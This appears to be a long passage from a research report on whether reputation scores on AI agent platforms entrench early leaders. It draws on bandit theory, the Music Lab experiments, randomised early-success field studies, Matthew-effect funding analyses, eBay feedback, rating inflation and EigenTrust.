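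Both algorithms eventually give the best agent nearly all the work, and the number of jobs they give a weaker agent grows only with the logarithm of the total. Dividing jobs in proportion to Beta scores also keeps giving every agent work, but it causes many more failures. The 70% agent would keep about 47% of the jobs forever, which would add nearly 5 failures per 100 jobs. So the urn model's mild exponents protect newcomers partly by wasting work, and a platform that explores deliberately can avoid most of that waste.

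### Whether clients will explore by themselves

Clients have little reason to explore, because the information mostly benefits whoever comes later. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that clients can permanently abandon a good option even when each makes a short series of choices and could benefit from what they learn. The expected loss still grows in proportion to time, so someone other than the clients has to organise the exploration.

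Differences in taste can help, since clients with unusual needs try unusual options. In *Balanced Social Learning*, Koh and Li (2025) examine a market with two options of unknown quality and clients who lean towards one or the other. When every review is public, good news about one option can draw away even the clients who would have preferred the other, so that a good option drops out of use. They show that a platform can get arbitrarily close to an efficient long-run outcome if it publishes nothing for a long initial period and then publishes everything, provided that both options attract some clients at the start. The drawback is that early clients have to choose without reviews.

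*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that check whether a firm fits a client's needs before buying, for example by asking a caterer about dates and dietary requirements. Easier checks improve long-run learning in the market. More thorough checks can make it worse if the platform records only that a firm failed, not which check it failed. A caterer who was fully booked then looks much like one who cannot meet the guests' dietary requirements, and later clients may give up on a useful firm too early.

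### Ratings as a barrier to entry

So far the set of agents has been fixed, but a newcomer also has to decide whether entering is worth the cost. *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models this decision. Firms are of high or low quality and do not know which when they enter. Each pays a fixed cost to enter and can serve only a limited number of customers. Prices are fixed. A firm's rating is the probability, given its reviews, that its quality is high.

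When the platform uses every review, customers who look at ratings visit only firms above some threshold. Those firms sell out and get reviews quickly. Firms below the threshold get reviews slowly, because their only customers are the few who choose at random. The firms would prefer the reverse, since a firm below the threshold has nothing to lose from more reviews and might rise above it, while a firm above has little to gain and might fall. In a 2018 version of the model, Vellodi also let firms leave the market, and found that some high-quality firms left too early.

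Vellodi then considers policies that ignore some fraction of a firm's new reviews, depending on its current rating, and looks for the one that is best for customers. Under the best policy, which works like tenure, the platform counts every review until a firm reaches a certain rating and then ignores new ones, so the firm keeps that rating for as long as it survives.

Protecting incumbents helps newcomers because newcomers who succeed become incumbents, and a safer reward for success makes the entry cost worth paying. More firms enter, and fewer customers find the good ones fully booked. The drawback is that some low-quality firms reach tenure by luck and keep it.

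The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about prices and capacity. If prices are flexible, full transparency is best among the same policies, because newcomers can attract customers by charging less, and the lowest-rated active firms even pay customers to try them. Vellodi's model allows for large capacities, but an AI agent that its operator can copy at will may have almost no capacity limit, and then customers gain little from having more firms that are merely good enough. For AI agents, the paper is better evidence that full transparency can discourage entry than that tenure is the right remedy.

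### Who pays for the trial

Trying a newcomer can be worthwhile for the market but not for the client who does it. Suppose the incumbent succeeds at 80% of jobs, one newcomer in four succeeds at 90%, and the others succeed at 60%. If twenty trial jobs are enough to tell them apart, a trial causes 2.5 more failures on average than giving those jobs to the incumbent. Because the trial has a one-in-four chance of finding a better agent, it then prevents an average of 24.5 failures over the next 980 jobs. That is almost ten times as many failures as it causes, but most of the benefit goes to other clients.

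*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) analyses the same problem in labour markets. Talent becomes visible only on the job, and then everyone can see it, so an employer who discovers a star has to pay the star's market wage or lose them to a rival. Workers could solve this by paying for their own trial or by committing to stay, but usually they can do neither. Employers then bid too much for experienced workers and try too few new ones, and the workforce fills up with people known to be mediocre.

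*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) tested this with four decades of performance records from one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced workers whom firms hired were less able than the average recent novice. About 40% fell short of the hiring standard that would maximise average ability in the long run. But replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

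Operators of AI agents may be able to pay for a trial more easily than most workers, since they can offer the first jobs cheaply. But in the two-period model of *Harvesting Ratings*, customers rate value for money, and later customers cannot tell whether a good rating came from quality or from a discount. Low-quality entrants get good ratings by charging low prices, which makes ratings less informative and so gives high-quality newcomers less reason to enter.

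Another option is to spread the burden of trying newcomers over many clients. *Recommender Systems as Incentives for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) shows that a platform can do this by recommending a new product to some users more warmly than the evidence supports. The best plan starts with very few such recommendations, increases them gradually and stops if the results are bad enough. This requires the platform to mislead some users slightly, but a platform that assigns jobs itself could instead set aside a few for newcomers.

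### A reputation worth protecting

An incumbent's advantage also gives its operator a reason to behave well. Suppose a good record earns an operator $2 more per job than a new account would, over the next 100 jobs. Secretly using a cheaper model would save $30, but there is a 30% chance that clients would notice and the record would become worthless. The expected loss from cheating is $60, more than the $30 saved. If the platform made entry so easy that a good record added only 50 cents per job, the expected loss would be $15, and the operator would gain on average by cheating. Scores therefore deter cheating partly because newcomers are at a disadvantage, especially where an operator can drop a damaged account and open another.

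The incentive works only while an agent's reputation is at risk, and it weakens as the agent's record grows. One failure lowers the Beta score of an agent with 8 successes in 10 jobs from 0.75 to 0.69. For an agent with 800 successes in 1,000 jobs, the drop is less than 0.001. Vellodi cites work by Johannes Hörner and Nicolas Lambert in which the rating system that best encourages effort phases out old information. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) also finds, in a model, that insiders have a stronger incentive to make an effort when ratings partly reflect that effort.

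Tenure does badly by this standard. Vellodi's model treats quality as fixed, so a tenured firm cannot let its standards slip. An AI agent's operator, however, could switch to a cheaper AI model once the agent's rating became permanent. The incentive argument therefore supports making a good reputation valuable, but not permanent.

### Two tests for a platform

The theory suggests two questions to ask about a real platform, and neither is about how large the leader's share is.

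A researcher could check whether the reputation score tracks quality by comparing it with results on hidden test tasks given to every agent, including agents that get no work.

The other is whether a better newcomer can displace the leader within a reasonable time. The platform can enter an agent that has no record but that it knows to be better, and count the jobs until that agent overtakes the leader. With a volume-based score and γ = 1, a newcomer 10% better than a veteran with 1,000 points would catch up when both had about 10³³ points, if their scores grew at the average rate. Under Thompson sampling, the newcomer would have about a one-in-five chance of getting the next job against the veteran with 80 successes in 100.

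## Experiments on people: what happens when early success is assigned at random

Experimenters can separate the effect of a head start from the effect of ability by assigning early success at random. If a coin toss decides which of 200 fundraising projects receive a first donation, the two groups are equally good on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the donation. Experimenters can also run the same market several times from scratch and see whether the same products win each time.

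### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, took the second approach. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly sent 20% of visitors to an "independent" world, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "influence" worlds, where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

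They ran this design twice with different people. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor. In the second, the influence worlds listed songs by number of downloads, so popular songs also had the best positions.

Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads in the independent world as a measure of its quality that did not depend on its popularity.

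In both experiments, showing download counts made the market more unequal. Downloads had a higher Gini coefficient in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, and the sorted list produced more inequality than the grid. But the Gini stayed fairly stable as more visitors arrived, so no song was visibly on course for a monopoly.

The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's market share differed more between two influence worlds than between two random groups of independent visitors, even though the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitor. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

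The comparison between the grid and the sorted list is weaker evidence than the comparison between worlds, because the experiments ran one after the other and drew different participants. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much. The sorted list also changed two things at once, making the counts more noticeable and pushing unpopular songs down the page.

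### Did the better songs recover?

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed the data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the songs' appeal, as measured by their ranking in the independent world. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the later downloads matched that ranking more closely than the earlier ones did.

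Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, recalculated the averages and found that the rank correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list. Van de Rijt calculated that later downloads by visitors who saw no counts would have produced correlations of 0.79 and 0.75, respectively. So when the experiment ended, the correction was nearly complete with the grid, but a gap remained with the sorted list. When language models did the choosing, they corrected themselves much less consistently.

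The one exception was a world with a sorted list, where a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other world. This result may have been chance, but van de Rijt acknowledges that it conflicts with the claim of self-correction.

The reanalysis is consistent with the original finding about inequality. Van de Rijt distinguishes between popularity that reverses the order of quality and popularity that only exaggerates differences in quality. Music Lab mostly showed exaggeration in the long run. A reputation system that behaved like this would usually rank the better agents highest, but it could give them far more work than their small advantage in quality would justify.

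In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real over time for most songs. Van de Rijt's reanalysis again found some recovery. In all 20 pairs of songs where the swap had favoured the worse one, the better song gained ground relative to the false counts. The original favourite, which the swap had sent to the bottom of the list, was already beating its partner in the second half of the downloads in both worlds, though in one only by 75 to 74.

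### When producers see the counts too

The songs in Music Lab stayed the same, but people who make things can copy whatever is popular. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,008 participants and 128 separate markets for small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed up to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. In half the markets, they also saw how often earlier participants had picked each image.

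Showing this popularity raised the Gini coefficient of success from 0.61 to 0.69. Picking images at random would have given about 0.5 in this design (an original calculation), so the feedback added to inequality that was already partly due to luck. The feedback also made the images in each market more alike, because participants preferred popular images and changed them less. For most of the experiment, independent raters found these images less creative and attractive. The difference seemed to shrink or reverse near the end, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

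On a platform for AI agents, operators who can see which agents get the most work might copy those agents. A newcomer would then compete with many close copies of the leader, and clients would have less variety even if no single account dominated.

### Random gifts in real communities

Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors studied this question on four real websites in 2014. *success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their experiments in detail. In each one, they gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success, then tracked what other users did. The results below don't count that initial success.

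| Site | Sample | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 unfunded projects | A donation | 39% attracted a donor | 70% attracted another donor |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly productive editors | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
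| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

On Kickstarter, projects with the gift received 2.49 later donations on average, against 1.11 for the others. The petition result was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.079).

Larger gifts did not bring proportionally larger gains. In a separate Kickstarter test, 32% of projects without a gift attracted later funding, compared with 74% of those with one initial donor and 87% of those with four. The first donor made the most difference, and the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no difference in how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews that started with four positive ratings later received slightly fewer positive ratings than reviews that started with one.

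These results fit a feedback exponent below 1 better than one above 1. Projects with four initial donors received 1.91 times as many later donations as projects with one, and an exponent of 0.5 would give a ratio of √4 = 2. This comparison is this report's own calculation, and it is rough because the difference was not significant and the projects did not compete for a fixed sum. But it suggests that a first success can matter a lot without starting a runaway process.

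The petition experiment left open whether its effect was real. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated it with 400 new petitions about economic inequality, giving each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. The average number of later signatures from people who signed only one of the petitions rose from 0.47 for petitions given 5 signatures to 0.81 for those given 59. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra signature.

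Those petitions never had enough signatures to reach the site's front page, so the experiment measured only how people react to a number they see and left out the effect of the extra visitors a popular petition normally gets. On an agent platform, a high score often has both effects, which could make the feedback much stronger.

A single vote can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on a news website an initial upvote or downvote. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary, one arbitrary positive rating generated herding. Users tended to correct undeserved downvotes, however. If clients of AI agents behaved the same way, a lucky first rating would help an agent more than an unlucky one would hurt it.

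### When a false lead lasts

Whether a worse option keeps its lead depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. Suppose 95% of early choosers took the worse option. If only 55% of the next choosers take it, its overall share falls, and later choosers see a smaller majority for it. Van de Rijt shows that the lead can last only if the option's share of new choices at some point reaches its share of past choices.

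People usually fall short of this. In a laboratory experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, participants earned money for guessing which of two urns a ball came from, after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of their predecessors had guessed wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong. When about 64% had, 57% did. In another study, showing people more than a million signatures on a petition, rather than fewer than 100, raised willingness to sign only from 62% to 67%.

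Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, such as wallpapers, song clips and presidential candidates. Between 31% and 41% of participants who saw no counts of past choices preferred the less popular option in each pair. Van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of about 93% of past choices. The first 100 participants to see the false counts chose it about half the time, but by the end the other option had won in all seven cases.

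The result changed when popularity also affected which options people could see. In another version, with about 550 participants, each person saw only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the program recorded that choice automatically. In two of the seven cases, the worse option now kept its lead.

A short calculation shows why limited exposure is so powerful. If an option holds a share x of past choices, and a person who sees both options picks it with probability p, its expected share of the next choices is

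x² + 2x(1 − x)p

because both predecessors chose it with probability x², and they chose different options with probability 2x(1 − x). Take x = 0.93 and p = 0.4. When everyone sees both options, the leader gets 40% of the next choices. When popularity controls exposure, it gets 91.7%, although most people who see both prefer its rival. The lead still shrinks, but about 40 times more slowly. If the counts persuade more than half of the people who see both, as happened in the two exceptional cases, it grows.

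Many reputation-weighted schemes are more like this version than like Music Lab's grid. Clients can't choose an overlooked agent if the platform assigns jobs automatically, and they are unlikely to if they read only the top of a ranked list. This lack of choice is a stronger reason to expect leads to last on such platforms than any tendency of people to follow the crowd.

Lock-in, a stable majority for the less appealing option, can occur even when everyone is shown both options. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, trace it to a jump in an option's chance of being chosen as soon as it moves slightly ahead. They prove that lock-in is possible whenever the size of this jump, M, is larger than d, the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. For instance, if M is 0.2 and d is 0.1 (a split of 55 to 45 at equal popularity),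 the chance of lock-in is at least 13%.

They tested this on data from three experiments with 57 questions in total. The worse option had a majority at the end of at least one trial in 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, but in only 5 of the 26 where it was not. The other two questions had too little data to estimate M. Some of these majorities might have disappeared in longer trials.

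One of the three experiments told Democrats and Republicans which party's supporters had agreed more with a statement so far, but not by how much. Lock-in occurred in 19 of its 20 questions, compared with 13 of 37 in the two experiments that showed counts. This comparison isn't randomised, and party loyalty may explain part of the difference. But it gives platforms some reason to be careful with "top-ranked" badges, which don't show how far ahead the leader is.

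### A first job for newcomers

A first job lets an employer observe the worker, whereas a donation or an upvote provides little information about the recipient. To test the value of such a job, Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and published ratings of their work. Hiring them improved their later employment, and so did more detailed ratings.

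This is direct evidence on the cold start problem. Some of the workers could already do the work but could not show it. The result fits Terviö's argument that employers try too few newcomers.

Newcomers might gain jobs only at other workers' expense, but Pallais estimated that the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost of the experiment under plausible assumptions. The result also suggests that, if a platform reserves some jobs for new agents, publishing an informative rating matters as well as the job itself.

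### Can wealth buy a better reputation?

In all of these experiments, the gift was itself a sign of success. For the full loop, resources must also improve reputation. *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, published in *Psychological Science*, tests that step with two economic games. The experimenters gave some participants more money than others and let them share it.

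People gave more back to wealthier givers than to poorer ones who had been equally generous. The wealthier givers also earned better reputations and therefore received more investment. A giver who shares 20 of 100 points and one who shares 2 of 10 both give away a fifth, but the recipient gets ten times as much from the first. In the games, participants who learned more from the amount they received than from the giver's generosity favoured wealthier givers most.

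This experiment is the closest human test of whether resources lead to trust, because the experimenters assigned the wealth and then observed both the reputation and the new investment. An operator with more money could benefit in a similar way by running its agents on a more expensive model or letting them work longer on each job. Clients would have good reason to rate the results higher, because they care about the work, not the effort relative to the budget. The ratings could then be accurate and still favour operators who started out rich.

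The games do not show how strong this effect would be in a market. People might judge a moral quality like generosity by the size of a gift, whereas a client may have clearer evidence of whether a translation is correct. The participants also could not build up their investments over many years.

### One round or many

Most of these experiments follow a single advantage for a short time. Music Lab's two experiments lasted 69 and 83 days, and the Epinions and Wikipedia results cover two weeks and one month, respectively. These periods are too short to tell compounding from a one-time gain. For example, an early success that raises an agent's income by 30% in the first round could lead to different outcomes. If every later round adds another 30%, the agent earns about 14 times as much as an otherwise equal rival after ten rounds. If the extra gain halves each round, it earns only about 1.7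 times as much.

Music Lab also leaves out gains in quality, since a song does not improve when more people download it. An AI agent can improve if its operator reinvests its early income, which would make it harder for rivals to catch up than it was for the better songs in Music Lab.

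## Records of science funding and online markets: do early winners stay ahead?

Most of the experiments on people ended within weeks or months. Records of research grants and online sales cover many years, so they can show whether early winners stay ahead. However, the early winners may have been better from the start.

### Merton and the Matthew effect

The term "Matthew effect" dates from *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who drew largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. They saw this mainly when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or independently made the same discovery. Merton found their testimony credible partly because the injustice they described benefited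 them. The name comes from the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given".

In one of Merton's examples, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper he had submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. A committee turned the paper down, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

Recognition also brings a scientist better facilities, which help produce more work and so more recognition. Merton saw the same pattern among universities, where prestige attracts money and promising students. Six leading universities had trained 22% of those with doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who later won a Nobel Prize. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the benefits of a famous university and how much from its ability to attract the best students.

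Merton thought the effect could also be useful. Scientists can't read everything, and a familiar name helps them choose, much as a reputation score helps a client choose an agent. But relying on names sometimes leads them to overlook important work by unknown people, such as Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity.

Merton also pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so it always excludes some people who are as good as its members. He called this the phenomenon of "the 41st chair". One way to test the Matthew effect is therefore to compare the last person to get a seat with the first person to miss out.

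### Just above and just below the funding line

This comparison is possible when research funders rank applications. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals and funds the top 15. The 1st and 100th probably differ in quality, but the order of the 15th and 16th may depend on which reviewers they happened to get. If applicants in 15th place later do much better than those in 16th, and no such gap opens between 14th and 15th, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs many funding rounds to average out chance, and it measures the effect of a grant only on applicants near the cutoff.

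Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to a Dutch programme that awards early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked applicants who did not win, pooling the results over many competitions.

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
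| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Eight years after the competition, applicants who narrowly won had received more than twice as much in further grants as those who narrowly missed, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the first grant. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the funding cutoff did not differ significantly.

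The gap had been only €40,000 after four years, so its later growth could reflect compounding, but the mid-career grant alone could account for most of it. That grant pays up to €800,000, so a 16-percentage-point higher chance of winning it is worth up to €128,000 on average (an original calculation). The Dutch data therefore show a large and lasting advantage, but not necessarily one that compounds in every round.

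Part of the gap arose because people who missed the first grant applied less often for the next one. If they had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded with one application in four, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing roughly 30% of the gap. If the winners had instead applied at the non-winners' rate of 40%, just over half of the gap would have disappeared. Both figures are rough, since the people who did not apply might have had better or worse chances than those who did. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference in applications.

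Among those who did apply, the earlier winners succeeded 44% of the time and the others 25%. Publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line, so better research does not seem to explain the gap. The first grant may have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write a better proposal, but Bol and colleagues could not tell which.

The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with almost 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of early winners received later funding, compared with 15% of other applicants. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall difference came from differences between the applicants rather than from the early award. There is still about a 9% probability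 that the true effect of the award is zero or negative.

Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the applications, using citations and review scores to estimate each applicant's quality. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. Earlier funding did not reliably raise review scores. They concluded that the Matthew effect comes mainly from who applies, not from reviewers favouring past winners. However, they could follow people only within one funder, so they could not distinguish rejected applicants who went to another funder from those who gave up.

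If AI agents have to bid for work, operators might likewise withdraw good agents after a few early losses. A platform that automatically considers every available agent for each job would avoid much of this problem.

### Does an early setback help?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used the same kind of comparison to study junior scientists who applied for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The grant was worth $1.3 million over five years on average. Their sample had 561 applicants who narrowly won and 623 who narrowly missed.

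Among those who stayed in the NIH system, people who had just missed funding and narrow winners published about the same number of papers. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, against 13.3% for the narrow winners. A near miss also raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

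That dropout rate makes the comparison difficult. Suppose each group starts with 50 stronger scientists, who have a 20% chance of a hit with each paper, and 50 weaker ones, who have a 10% chance. If all the winners stay, their average hit rate is 15%. If 20 of the weaker scientists leave the other group, its average rises to 16.25%, even though no one has improved.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the winners with the weakest records until both groups had lost the same fraction of people. The near-miss group still did better, so they concluded that the setback itself had probably helped.

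Traag and colleagues object that this correction can be too weak. For example, 50 of 100 winners might apply again regardless of how their research is going, while only the 40 most successful of 100 rejected applicants do. Removing the worst 10 winners then means comparing the best 40 of 50 fairly ordinary winners with the best 40 of 100 rejected applicants.

When Traag and colleagues included the people who never applied again, they found almost no difference in citations between the two groups near the funding line. A reviewer of their paper said that the apparent benefit of a setback seemed to come from only one of the six funders. The evidence that failure improves researchers is therefore weak.

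These comparisons also provide little evidence that the money itself improved the research, which it would have to do for resources to lead to a better reputation on merit. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), likewise found that winners later raised more money than non-winners but did not differ from them in academic output overall. Among women, however, winners gained more in citations and influence than non-winners.

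The NIH comparison is a weak test of the effect of funding, though. Over the first five years, the narrow winners received only $0.29 million more per person from the NIH than those who just missed, so many in the second group must have found other NIH funding.

### What prestige adds to finished work

One way to isolate the effect of reputation is to study existing work, which later money can't improve. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied 3,636 papers that scientists had published before becoming investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment in American biomedicine with a large research budget. They paired each paper with a similar one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. The two papers came from the same journal and year and had almost the same number of citations before the appointment.

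Across all the pairs, the appointment raised citations only slightly and briefly. The effect was clearest for papers from the year before the appointment. Over the next ten years, these papers gained 24 more citations than their counterparts, which averaged 68. Older papers gained little or nothing.

Prestige mattered more where quality was harder to judge. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on newer topics. Scientists who were less eminent before the appointment benefited more than those already famous, which would tend to limit how far ahead the leaders can get.

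Even the main effect is open to some doubt. The gain appears in papers published the year before, which have had little time to collect citations, so the matching is least reliable for them. The selection committee might have recognised good recent papers before the citations showed it. Azoulay and colleagues found that other elite scientists, the group from which the committee comes, did not account for the extra citations, but that doesn't rule out good judgement by the committee.

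The study also shows that researchers can easily overestimate the effect of prestige. When Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists, the new investigators had a clear advantage. That advantage shrank by more than a third when they also matched the papers by journal. An analysis of AI agents could overestimate the effect of reputation in the same way if it compared only their overall records, because two agents with equal records may now be doing work of different quality.

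### Negative feedback on eBay

Online markets record sales and ratings much more often than funders award grants. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's first negative rating cut weekly sales growth from 5% to −8%. After ten weeks at those rates, sales would be down 57% instead of up 63%.

This reaction is strong given that a single negative rating barely changed a seller's volume-based score on eBay at the time, for example from 500 to 499. Buyers apparently responded to the negative rating itself and not just the total. A volume-based score therefore may not protect a leader if clients can also see its failures.

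After a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived 25% faster but had much less impact. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

That last pattern has at least two possible explanations. Bad ratings may drive sellers out, or sellers who already plan to leave may stop making an effort because they no longer need a good reputation. The drop in sales after a first negative rating is also ambiguous, since a seller whose service is getting worse could lose customers even without the rating. Cabral and Hortaçsu's results fit the idea that feedback disciplines sellers, but nobody assigned the negative ratings at random.

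### Rating inflation

Negative feedback can hold back a leader only if clients are willing to give it. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. On the freelancing site oDesk, the average rose by about one star over seven years.

Some of this increase could reflect better service. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Filippas and colleagues, attributes at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards among raters. Its explanation is that giving a bad rating has downsides for the rater, such as a possible complaint from the other party, and that what counts as bad depends on the ratings everyone else gives. Once most workers have five stars, four stars can hurt someone's chances of being hired, so fewer clients are willing to give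 four.

A change in the marketplace's rules supported this explanation. Clients gave candid feedback when it was private, but scores began to inflate once the site made feedback public.

Inflation's effect on concentration depends on how clients respond. If two agents succeed at 90% and 70% of their jobs, but clients report only one failure in ten, their apparent success rates are 99% and 97%. If the platform divides work in proportion to these rates, the better agent's share falls from 56% to 50.5%. Inflation by itself therefore makes this kind of allocation more equal, but only by giving more work to the weaker agent.

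Rating inflation also makes it harder for a good newcomer to stand out. Telling 99% from 97% takes about 13 times as many ratings as telling 90% from 70% (an original calculation). If every agent's average looks excellent, clients may turn to the number of ratings instead, and inflation could then increase concentration after all. Filippas and colleagues' data show that ratings rose, but not that clients made this switch or that concentration increased as a result.

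AI platforms could avoid some of this inflation by keeping individual ratings private, or by scoring agents with automatic tests where the task allows it.

### How often leaders lose their place

US health research funding is quite concentrated. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* cites earlier work showing that 10% of NIH-funded researchers hold 40% of the money, and that few researchers move in or out of the top ranks. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* cites a finding that the top 1% of researchers hold about 10% of NIH project grants.

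Early winners of science grants often go years without winning another. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who received their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had not won another grant of this kind. The group at the top could still be stable, because most first-time winners never reach it. A platform could likewise keep the same few leaders every year while many newcomers fail.

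University rankings can be stable too. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* (2025) reports earlier findings that very few German universities with highly cited research moved up or down the rankings. The country's Excellence Initiative gave selected universities extra money, but most of them had held leading or average positions before it began.

Stable rankings like these do not show whether ability or a head start keeps the leaders on top. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes that some advantage for past grant winners is reasonable when researchers differ in quality, but the funding system may exaggerate those differences.

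It is hard to decide who counts as a competitor for online work. Thomas (2025), in *Who really benefits from the online gig economy?*, puts the number of workers registered on online gig platforms at more than 160 million, only a small fraction of whom are working at any one time. Thomas argues that workers who get hired keep a significant share of the value they help create, and that those who find no work most need protection.

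We can infer little about concentration from that fraction alone, because some of the idle workers may have applied for hundreds of jobs without success, while others may have signed up once and forgotten about it. To tell these groups apart, a platform would need to record unsuccessful bids, as funders do with rejected applications. It could then repeat the near-threshold comparison with agents that narrowly won or lost their first job.

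## Tests in computer systems: file-sharing networks and routing inside neural networks

The designers of a computer system can log every request, including the ones a participant lost, and rerun the system under a different rule. Engineers have done this with two feedback loops much like the one on agent platforms. In file-sharing networks, trusted computers received more requests and so had more chances to earn trust. Inside large neural networks, the parts that received more training data improved faster and then received even more.

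### EigenTrust

In a peer-to-peer network, people download files directly from each other's computers, and some computers send fakes or viruses. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed giving every computer a global trust value based on its past uploads (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

For each source, a computer subtracts the number of bad files it has received from the number of good ones and sets negative results to zero. It then divides each result by the sum across all sources to get cᵢⱼ, the fraction of computer i's trust that goes to computer j. This is close to scoring sources by volume. If a computer has received nine good files from one source, one from another, and no bad files from either, the first source gets 90% of its trust.

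The network then combines these opinions and gives more weight to those of trusted computers:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

t is the list of trust values, which add up to 1, and C is the table of fractions cᵢⱼ. With the ᵀ, the formula adds up the trust each computer receives, not the trust it gives. The list p covers a few computers that the designers trust from the start, and a sets how much these count. Because t is on both sides, the network starts with a guess for t and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. In a simulation with 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

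Suppose there are three computers, A, B and C. Only A is pre-trusted, and a = 0.2. A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C, B splits its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to B.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.488 | 0.200 |
| Final | 0.362 | 0.404 | 0.234 |

In round 1, for example, B gets 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6. B finishes ahead of A. Kamvar and colleagues also found in their simulations that pre-trusted computers rarely had the highest trust values.

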